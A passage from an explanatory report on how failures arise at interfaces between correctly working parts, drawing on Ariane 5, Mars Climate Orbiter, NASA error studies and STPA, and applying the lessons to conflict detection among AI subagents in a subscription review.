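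Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later. Together, the two teams had already had the necessary facts for five months. The same conversation in April might have taken longer to produce an answer, though, because people look harder after a loss.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 was a new European rocket that reused guidance software from the smaller Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it broke up about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident through four parts:

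| Part | What it had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment software in the guidance units | Keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off | Produced a number too large for the next step to convert |
| Active guidance unit | After any software error, report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor | Shut down and sent diagnostic data |
| Backup guidance unit | Take over if the active unit failed | Had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason |
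| Main computer | Steer the rocket using data from a working guidance unit | Read the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits |

The alignment software had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets.

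The number that caused the error was related to horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The software tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of this variable on Ariane 4.

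The supplier of the guidance unit had followed its specification. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that document, so nothing in it contradicted the old assumption about speed. The code had no way to store or check the assumption, as *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) points out. The justification for leaving the variables unprotected was documented elsewhere, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the volume of documents had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers.

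Either of two tests could have revealed the problem:

- **A test of the guidance unit alone.** Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals for Ariane 5's flight. They didn't, because the specification they were testing against left out the trajectory.
- **A simulation of the whole flight.** The original plan was to include the real guidance units. In 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models, partly because the units had supposedly passed all the necessary tests on their own. Engineers also worried that the artificial signals would be too imprecise and that real equipment couldn't simulate some failures.

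The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the technical objections valid but thought the project should have accepted a less precise simulation to test the whole system. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The backup couldn't help because it ran the same software and received almost the same inputs. The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. A second subagent asked to repeat a piece of work has a similar weakness if it uses the same model and brief.

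### How often interfaces are at fault

Accident reports can't show what share of faults arise at interfaces, but records of software errors give some idea. Lutz (1993) classified errors found while testing NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (acolyer, 2017) reports that 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had serious or catastrophic effects. Software that did the wrong thing accounted for 52% of these on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The rest were missing operations, wrong limits or conditions, and interface faults, so interface faults made up less than about half of the safety-related errors on either spacecraft.

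Packt's textbook *Real-World Interfacing* credits Lutz with a figure of 44%, but this combines misunderstood interfaces with missing requirements for handling unexpected conditions, so it is not an estimate for interfaces alone.

Lutz found that safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, not within a team. The other kinds of fault came mainly from misunderstood requirements. One of Lutz's recommendations, as acolyer quotes it, was to "modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication".

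A later study comes closer to counting interactions. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, examined 326 reports of unexpected behaviour during tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers, and 189 reports of critical problems on seven spacecraft already in flight. They looked for cases where the engineers discovered a new requirement or found that they had misunderstood an existing one:

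| What the engineers discovered | Rover tests (326 reports) | Spacecraft in flight (189 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement, fixed in the software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction between requirements, fixed by a new procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding, fixed in the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding that led to no change | 22 | 4 |

In one in-flight interaction, a problem occurred when two streams of data were sent at the same time, and the engineers added a rule to send only one at a time. In another, new commands went into memory that was already in use, and the spacecraft lowered its orbit twice instead of once.

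These interactions make up about 1% of the test reports and 4% of the critical flight reports. The true share is probably higher, because many of the missing requirements found in testing also concerned timing or start-up between components. Counting all of them as interactions would raise the test share to about 12%. The test and flight columns aren't directly comparable, since the flight reports include only critical problems. Still, the narrow counts are similar to those for AI agents, where a strict definition of lost interactions covered only a few percent of recorded problems.

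NASA (2013) describes a broader review in which most of 130 root causes came from a poor understanding of "a function or interface", not from coding errors. This finding supports checking what each part is supposed to do, but it doesn't separate misunderstandings within a part from those between parts.

### How many conditions have to coincide

Engineers can sometimes test for interactions without knowing where they are. In an example from Kuhn (2012), a medical device fails only when its altitude setting is zero and its flow rate is below 2.2 litres per minute. A test with only one of these conditions passes, but any test with both finds the fault.

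Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions real failures require. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and processing scientific data and compared them with results from earlier studies:

| Software | Main result |
|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 cases) | Testing all pairs of settings would reveal 97% of the faults, and the hardest needed four conditions |
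| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software for a NASA spacecraft | Testing all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of planning error, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface components |
| Operating-system functions in 15 commercial systems | Testing single values triggered over 80% of the detected errors |

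Across all the software for which they had complete counts, including the NASA data system, no failure needed more than six conditions.

Testing every small combination of settings takes far fewer tests than testing every full combination. Three on/off settings have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values: one with all three settings off, and one for each of the three ways to have exactly two on. If a fault depends on only two settings, at least one of these tests will include the combination that causes it. The tests would still miss a fault that occurs only when all three settings are on.

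The savings grow quickly with size. With 20 settings and 10 possible values for each, there are 10^20 complete combinations. But each test sets all 20 values at once, so it covers 190 pairs. The totals are as follows:

| Size of combination | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 19,000 | 190 | 100 |
| Triples | 1,140,000 | 1,140 | 1,000 |
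| Groups of four | 48,450,000 | 4,845 | 10,000 |

Some overlap between tests is unavoidable. One tool covers all the pairs in 180 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering groups of four would take about 20,000. If each setting has v values, covering groups of n settings takes at least v^n tests, and the number needed in practice rises only slowly as more settings are added. If testing pairs reveals most faults and testing triples reveals most of the rest, a team can find nearly all of them with a manageable number of tests. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, recommends testing groups of up to four to six settings when strong assurance is needed.

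The evidence is biased because it covers only failures that someone noticed and could explain. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 didn't contain enough information to count the conditions, and those may have been the more complicated ones. NIST's archived page *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of its studies used errors planted by researchers. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the limit of six has since held across thousands of failure reports, but adding more reports doesn't remove the bias.

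A failure triggered by few conditions can still involve many parts. Kuhn and colleagues count Ariane 5 as a failure with one condition, a horizontal speed higher than on earlier rockets. But the accident also depended on a leftover function, an unprotected conversion, a rule about shutting down and a computer that misread diagnostic data. Testing every pair of values from Ariane 4's range would have missed the problem, while one test at Ariane 5's speed would have found it. This kind of testing can find unexpected combinations only among values that the testers chose to include. It is also less suited to failures that depend on the order of events.

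### Two theories of accidents among sound parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that a system can have an accident even if every component meets its specification, because a specification for one component can't guarantee that the combination is safe. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (acolyer, 2017), a summary of Leveson's work, reports that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software did what its designers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole. Teams building individual components have little control over such interactions, so someone has to analyse the whole system. Leveson's method for this, STPA, looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between parts.

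The guidance unit on Ariane 5 was designed to shut down after an error. This is reasonable when one unit is faulty and its backup is healthy, but disastrous when both have the same fault. The hardware worked, so making it more reliable wouldn't have helped.

Accidents can make interaction faults look more common than they are, because tests of individual components remove many component faults before launch. Suppose a project starts with 90 faults inside components and 10 faults in the interactions between them. If testing removes 95% of the component faults and 20% of the interaction faults, about 4.5 component faults and 8 interaction faults remain. Interaction faults then make up 64% of the total, up from 10% at the start. Leveson's argument still shows that checking the parts is not enough, but a list of accidents can't show that most faults in a divided project come from interactions.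 The records also have gaps. Leveson notes that several accident reports implicated the software without any investigation of how it was developed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more pessimistically in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems with two features. Their parts can affect each other in unexpected ways that operators can't easily see, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow also argued that added safety devices can create new interactions.

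Ariane 5 fits this description well, because its two guidance units failed within a tenth of a second of each other and the rocket broke up about two seconds later. The Mars Climate Orbiter fits it poorly, because its navigators had about five months between the first warning signs and the loss of the spacecraft.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling in advance, and it is easy to call a system complex after its parts have interacted badly. Even if accidents in such systems are inevitable, a particular accident may have been preventable. One feasible simulation would probably have exposed the Ariane 5 fault.

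### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents can make the same kind of mistake that caused the orbiter accident, in which two sides interpret the same number differently. In the subscription review, a subagent reports that a tool has three users, meaning people, and the main agent takes the three to be everything that depends on the tool. The coding agents that disagreed over whether file permissions were a number or text also made this kind of mistake.

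The company could also reuse an assumption that no longer holds, as Ariane 5's engineers did. Suppose it gives a subagent last year's list of tools that are safe to cancel, which someone compiled before the cheap tool was connected to the invoicing system. The list was correct then, and rereading it won't reveal the problem unless it includes the conditions under which it was correct.

The frequencies carry over much less well. Lutz and Mikulski counted problems, not interfaces, so we don't know how many interfaces worked. Accident reports are worse for estimating failure rates, because nobody writes a comparable report on an uneventful mission. NASA's second report on the orbiter drew on some successful missions, but to find lessons rather than to calculate a failure rate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal successfully with "literally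 thousands of problems and potential failures".

Even a low failure rate per interface can make at least one failure likely in a large project. If a spacecraft had 1,000 independent interfaces and each had a 0.1% chance of a serious hidden mismatch, the chance of at least one would be 63%. An agent run might depend on only 15 unstated assumptions, but if each had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 26%. These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown for both kinds of project.

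Spacecraft engineers agree on most interfaces before they build the parts. After Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, NASA's investigators could recommend an audit of all the data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin because a document stated what the data should contain. A main agent often invents its interfaces while writing the briefs, so there may be no document to check the data against. It could state the units, definitions and limits before it starts the subagents, but Ariane 5 shows that a written specification can still omit a critical fact.

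Lutz's advice about communication is also hard to apply. NASA's investigators recommended daily meetings and suggested placing a navigator with the spacecraft guidance team. AI agents can exchange messages much more easily, but in CooperBench the GPT-5 pairs succeeded no more often when they could message each other. People on a long project can learn over months what another team needs to know, whereas a subagent usually starts with only its brief.

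Agents do have an advantage in testing. The Ariane engineers couldn't reproduce a whole flight on the ground and had to decide which equipment to simulate. A main agent working on software can often run the real combined program many times during one task. NASA advises spacecraft teams to "test-like-you-fly", with real sensors connected, and the equivalent test may take a coding agent only a few minutes. Pairwise testing can also help if the program has a known list of settings and a way to recognise a wrong result, but it doesn't suit a recommendation to cancel a subscription, which has neither.

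## Tests of steps that look for conflicts between the parts

The company can't run its subscription plan like a program to see whether it fails, so it has to look for conflicts in the subagents' reports before it acts. Merging agents don't reliably do this unprompted. In one case from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), three agents passed their work to a fourth, which wrote the plan for a data system. One of the three had set a 97-day retention period for raw data and required the system to disguise personal details. The final plan covered hosting and processor targets but omitted both requirements. In another case, the merging agent omitted a rule about approved software sources that an earlier agent had labelled a "Critical Security Constraint". Both runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model.

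A tension-extraction step gives this job a stage of its own:

1. Each subagent returns its claims, the evidence for them, the assumptions they rest on and the questions it couldn't answer.
2. An agent compares these across the parts. It looks for claims that can't both hold, and for places where one part relies on something that another part may change.
3. It lists the conflicts and dependencies it finds, with the source of each.
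4. The main agent sends each item back to a subagent, reopens the source or asks a person. Anything it can't resolve stays on the list.
5. The main agent writes the result and checks it against the list.

In the subscription review, the spending subagent proposes cancelling the cheap tool and says it assumes nothing else needs it. The usage subagent reports three human logins and asks what the service account is for, since it produces most of the activity. The service account could contradict the spending subagent's assumption, so the main agent asks the usage subagent to open the settings page, which shows orders going to the invoicing system.

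No published experiment appears to have compared the same divided system with and without this whole procedure. Researchers have tested several of its steps, but the most direct test gave a discouraging result.

### Giving the merging agent a list of conflicts

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different functions for the same Python class, which groups data with the functions that use it. Neither agent could see the code that set up the data. One had instructions to store data as lists, and the other as dictionaries, which find each item by a label. Each agent's functions could make sense alone but fail when combined with the other's.

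A simple program then compared the structure of the two pieces of code and listed their mismatches, and a third agent merged the pieces. The experiment varied whether this agent received the list of conflicts, and whether it received the full specification or only the functions' names and inputs. These are the average shares of tests passed on 53 tasks:

| Specification given to the merging agent | Without conflict list | With conflict list |
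|---|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The list of conflicts didn't help. Chacón Sartori suggests that knowing two agents disagree about a data structure is useless without knowing what the right structure is. The 6.6-point drop with the full specification may be due to chance, because each condition had one run per task and results varied widely between tasks.

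This is a harder test for the list than the subscription review would be. The merging agent had both short pieces of code in its context, so it could have seen what was on the list without being told. A main agent that has only summaries could learn more from a comparison that leads it back to the sources. The high score with the full specification is also weak evidence about merging. A single agent that wrote the whole class from the same specification passed 88.3% of the tests, so the merging agent may have rewritten the code instead of merging it.

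The program that found the conflicts was also limited. Across 204 attempts to combine the agents' code directly, it flagged 63% of the combinations that failed, and 75% of those it flagged did fail. When the agents had the least information, 96.7% of flagged combinations failed, but so did 84% of all combinations. With full specifications, 43.5% of flagged combinations failed, compared with 35% of all combinations, so a flag was weak evidence of failure. The program couldn't detect a conflict when two agents both used dictionaries but labelled the items differently.

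### What each part hands over

A comparison of the subagents' work can use only what they report. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets a fixed format for these reports. Each worker reads one piece of a long text and returns the relevant facts, the reasoning from those facts to an answer, the answer, and a confidence score from 0 to 5. If the reports are too long to merge at once, the system first condenses groups of them into the same format.

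Workers may use a confidence scale differently, so Zhou and colleagues gave them all the same scored examples. For a text saying that Jerry can swim and wants to be an athlete, "Jerry can swim" scores 5, "Jerry will become a swimming athlete" scores 3, and "Jerry can play chess" scores 0. When two workers disagree, the merging model can then give more weight to the better-supported answer.

They tested this with Llama 3 70B, which could read only 8,000 tokens at a time, on texts that averaged more than 100,000. The table gives scores out of 100:

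| System | Looking up facts | English questions and summaries | Finding bugs in code | Finding a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without the shared confidence examples | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| Also without the structured reports | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

Most of the benefit came from the structured reports. Removing them lowered scores by another 34 points in finding a number, 13 in English and 12 in code, but not in looking up facts, where a bare answer contains everything the merge needs. This supports asking subagents for facts and reasoning as well as conclusions. The experiment doesn't show how much comparing the reports helped, because no version kept the structured reports but ignored conflicts when merging them.

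Confidence scores wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the subscription review either. The usage subagent could correctly assign full confidence to its finding that three employees use the cheap tool.

Akay and colleagues cite two successors to the method: a 2025 version and an extension called ToM, which arranges a document as a tree and reasons through it level by level. Their own system, which gives each document to a separate subagent, shows how a merge can discourage the discovery of conflicts. The merging model's instructions are to keep only information that directly helps answer the question and to discard anything tangential. They don't mention looking for contradictions. A remark about a service account could easily seem tangential to a question about how many employees use a tool.

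By contrast, *MAVEN* (2026) tells its merging agent to identify what several drafts agree on, where they contradict each other and what only one of them contains, and then to write a combined draft. This is close to a tension-extraction step, but all the drafts follow the same plan and cover the same material, so it is easy to compare, for example, the dates two drafts give for one event. A report on logins and a report on prices may make no claims about the same thing, which would leave the merging agent with nothing to compare directly.

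### Getting the parts to say more

In HiddenBench, agents often failed because none of them mentioned the decisive facts. Li and colleagues tried to fix this with a short protocol. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The instructions don't reveal that the agents have different information.

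On 18 tasks with four agents each, the protocol raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Forced disclosure had raised accuracy above 90% with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks, so the protocol achieved most of that gain without forcing disclosure.

The agents must have chosen their facts fairly well. In the flood task, each agent knows seven shared facts and one private one. An agent that picked four of its eight facts at random would include the private one half the time, and all four agents would do so only 6% of the time. Asking for an objection may have helped, because the private facts in these tasks tend to count against the favourite. But Li and colleagues tested the protocol as a whole, so we can't tell how much the objections and the facts each contributed to the gain.

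Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, decides after each message what the group should do next. Each agent gives a probability for each option. The system measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added a new fact or repeated an old one, and how long the discussion is. It also checks for premature consensus, defined as more than 70% confidence early in the discussion when the latest message added little evidence.

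From these measurements, a controller chooses one of four moves:

- challenge the leading answer
- ask a dissenting agent to explain its view
- ask for a fact that nobody has shared
- ask an agent that has spoken little to contribute its evidence

Some versions can also call a vote. The version with fixed rules allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one option has strong support, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature consensus.

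The version with fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 70%. Letting a language model choose the moves did no better than the fixed rules, at 80%. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the move that brings in quieter agents. On the generated travel-planning tasks, the best version reached 66.8%, compared with 49.8% for taking turns.

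Babu and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the controller's proposed move is nearly as good as the best one available, judged by the system's own score for the discussion after one more message. This doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. To calculate the guarantee, the system also has to try every available move before keeping one, so the final transcript shows only part of the work.

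These results are the best evidence for sending questions back to the subagents. As with forced disclosure, though, each missing fact was already in some agent's context, as one of only a few facts there. A subagent that never opened the settings page can't report the connection, however well the main agent asks.

### How well models recognise conflicts

A comparing agent that has both facts still has to notice that they conflict. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this with workplace rules in *CLASH*. They count two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no course of action satisfies both. A strict leave policy for temporary staff doesn't contradict a generous one for professors, because nobody is subject to both.

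One of the collections had 100 documents from a local government, with 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs of clauses. To avoid sending every pair to a language model, CLASH finds the clauses most likely to conflict with each one, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. A small model narrows these to 490, and a stronger model then judges each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair.

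With GPT-5.1 as the final judge, CLASH found 76 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 5 false alarms. When GPT-5.1 received only the two clauses, without the surrounding text, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because the next sentence contained an exception. In a collection of university regulations, it found 43 of 50 contradictions with or without the surrounding text, but including that text cut false alarms from 29 to 6.

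These false-alarm counts are probably too low because they leave out many flagged pairs in which a planted clause appeared with a real clause other than its intended partner. When Sami and colleagues ran CLASH on 750 pages of US Defense Department personnel rules with nothing planted in them, a vote by several models and a manual check reduced 30 candidate conflicts to two real ones. The researchers also confirmed three real contradictions in the university regulations, so the method can find problems that an organisation has overlooked.

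The misses matter more for divided work, because the models missed contradictions between documents more often than those within a single document. In the local government collection, they found 82% to 94% of the planted contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The difference was smaller in the university collection, where they found 85% to 89% within a document and 74% to 83% between documents. When GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected a real contradiction, it had usually decided that the two clauses covered different situations.

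Giving the judge more freedom didn't help. Versions that could search for more text, call other tools or debate the answer scored an F1 of at most 0.69 on the local government documents, compared with 0.84 for the simple judge. The exception was a version that rechecked only uncertain cases. It scored almost the same as the simple judge on those documents but worse on the university's. Sami and colleagues think the extra text gave the models unrelated material they could use to explain away a conflict. A main agent that reopens a source may therefore do better with a specific passage than with the whole document.

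Real contradictions can also be harder to find than planted ones. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that looks for conflicts as new documents enter a collection. It filters out pairs of passages that aren't similar enough, then uses a model to check the rest. On business-style PDF files with altered passages, the model caught 78.7% of the conflicts that passed the filter. On a set of real contradictions, the model caught 67.4% overall, 75.2% of the explicit ones, and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. However, 15.8% of the real contradictions weren't similar enough to pass the filter. The filter and the model together would catch 59.5%.

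A similarity filter is better at matching two versions of the same rule than at finding a connection between a report on logins and a report on invoicing, which may share hardly any words. A model can instead be asked to read everything and list the contradictions, but this raises many false alarms. When Sami and colleagues tried it with Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, one document at a time, the models found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of the conflicts they reported were real.

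*LegalWiz* (2025) found a similar trade-off in detecting contradictions within legal documents. A small model trained to compare sentences caught 81.6% of them with a precision of 37.3%, while a language model caught 76.3% with a precision of 74.4%. Combining the two gave the best results.

False alarms are a particular problem when real conflicts are rare. Suppose one of the company's 780 pairs of tools has a harmful connection, and the comparing agent catches 76% of real conflicts but also flags 2% of harmless pairs. It will raise about 16 false alarms, and fewer than one in 20 of the conflicts it lists will be real. A person could check 16 false alarms, but with 1.5 million pairs, the same 2% rate would produce 30,000 of them.

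The detection rates may also be too optimistic for the subscription review, because a dependency isn't a contradiction. "Three employees log in" and "the tool sends orders to the invoicing system" can both be true. The problem appears only when someone decides to cancel one tool and keep the other. A tension-extraction step therefore has to compare facts with proposed actions. Sometimes it has to compare three or more items at once, and forty tools have 9,880 possible triples.

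### Agreeing on interfaces before the work starts

A main agent can prevent some conflicts by settling the interfaces before it starts the subagents. Chacón Sartori tested a simple form of this on 50 tasks by showing both agents the code that set up the class's data. The pair's average score rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. The same code also raised a single agent's score from 61.1% to 72.3%, so the gap between one agent and two narrowed by only about four points. The two agents still had instructions to prefer different structures, which probably made the remaining gap larger than usual.

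Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, went further and had software enforce the agreements. Each worker declares what its part of a program will provide, such as a function's name, its inputs and what it returns. The software then does three things:

- It creates placeholders so that other workers can write code that uses the function before it exists.
- It compares the finished code with the declaration and rejects it if they don't match.
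- If a worker changes a declaration, everyone who depends on it must read the new version before finishing.

Workers also record useful discoveries, and the software shows these to any worker who opens the related code. The comparison team also had three workers, with the same plan and division of files, but they exchanged ordinary messages. Across five models and three benchmarks, the team with enforced agreements passed 52.1% of the tests on average, compared with about 41% for the team with messages and 47.1% for a single agent.

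This is good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show what the interface agreements contributed to accuracy. Xue and colleagues separated the agreements from the shared discoveries only when measuring token use, and found that adding the agreements reduced token use by 13.2%. In that analysis, the checks rejected at least one piece of code in 54% of the tasks.

The checks cover the form of the code much better than its meaning. Unless the declarations include units, a unit mismatch like the one on Mars Climate Orbiter could pass, because both sides can correctly declare the value as a number.

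Wang et al. (2026), in *CodeTeam*, removed parts of another coding system one at a time. On 24 tasks, the full system passed 55.0% of the tests:

| Change | Effect on tests passed |
|---|---|
| Replace the shared design and its interfaces with direct coding | −5.3 points |
| Keep the interface descriptions but stop updating them | −3.4 points |
| Stop testing and repairing the combined code | −7.2 points |

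After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only testing and repair had a statistically significant effect. Removing the shared design also removed much of the planning, so that change doesn't isolate the effect of the interfaces. The results suggest that written interfaces help, but they don't justify skipping a test of the combined code.

### Starting from the action

STPA, the method Leveson developed for analysing accidents, starts with what could go wrong, whereas the methods above start with what the parts report or declare. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Next, they look for control actions that would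 be unsafe in some context. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Analysts consider four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Here is how they could apply to the subscription review:

| What can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Taking the action | Cancelling the cheap tool cuts off orders to the invoicing system |
| Not taking it | Nobody cancels an unwanted annual contract, and it renews |
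| Taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The company cancels the tool before it has set up another connection |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The company stops running the old and new connections side by side before it has checked a full month of invoices |

The first row prompts someone to ask what depends on the cheap tool even if no report mentions a connection. The method also scales better than comparing every pair, since asking about cancellation in these four ways for 40 tools takes at most 160 questions. Each question can be hard to answer, though, and an analyst who leaves a connection out of the diagram may overlook it again when answering the questions.

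Older methods mainly cover component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, analysts work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. FMEA wouldn't lead them to the broken integration, because the usage report is accurate and both tools work. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason for using STPA, which also covers mismatched timing and wrong assumptions between parts that function correctly.

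A method designed to cover more kinds of hazard may not help analysts find more real ones. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar to fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its possible causes. It says STPA covers a broader set of scenarios, including accidents in which nothing fails. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study of a four-wheel-drive system that found STPA much faster than the alternatives, but speed doesn't show which hazards each method missed. Comparing the number of hazards found is difficult because nobody has a complete list for a new system, and a method can score well by producing many unlikely ones.

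### One agent, or a test of the whole

The company could also avoid the problem by giving everything to one agent. If each of its 40 tools comes with 10,000 tokens of records, the total is 400,000 tokens, which fits in a current context window. In Akay and colleagues' comparison, the single model did better, but dividing the work saved money. Comparing the subagents' reports thoroughly would use up some of that saving.

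For larger tasks, it is less clear whether a team or a single agent is better. Xue and colleagues' team of agents did better than one agent on average, but it used 46% more tokens, and in a separate run with Claude Opus 4.6 a single agent did best on the easy tasks. When the main agent could choose the size of the team, it gave 39 of 104 tasks to one worker. Those tasks took about half as long as with three workers, and the average score was the same.

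One agent with all the facts can still overlook a connection, as the agents in Babu and colleagues' full-information test did. Much of a tension-extraction step works without dividing the task. The company could give one agent all the records and then ask it to list what each proposed cancellation would affect.

Testing the combined product can expose conflicts that nobody suspected, such as the nine failures in the file-handling library that Li et al. describe, but only in the behavior that the tests exercise. Wang et al. had an agent write its own tests, and the projects it accepted passed only 55.2% of the benchmark's tests on average, compared with 40.0% for those it rejected.

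In the subscription review, the main agent should look for conflicts that involve the tools it proposes to cancel. If it wants to cancel five of the 40 tools, only 185 of the 780 possible pairs include at least one of them. It can narrow the search further by asking a subagent what would stop working without each of the five, and requiring the subagent to open the tool's settings before answering. That would find the link to the invoicing system even if none of the original reports mentioned it. It could still miss a connection that doesn't appear in the settings, such as a script that an employee wrote years ago, so the company should switch off each of the five tools for a day before cancelling its contract.
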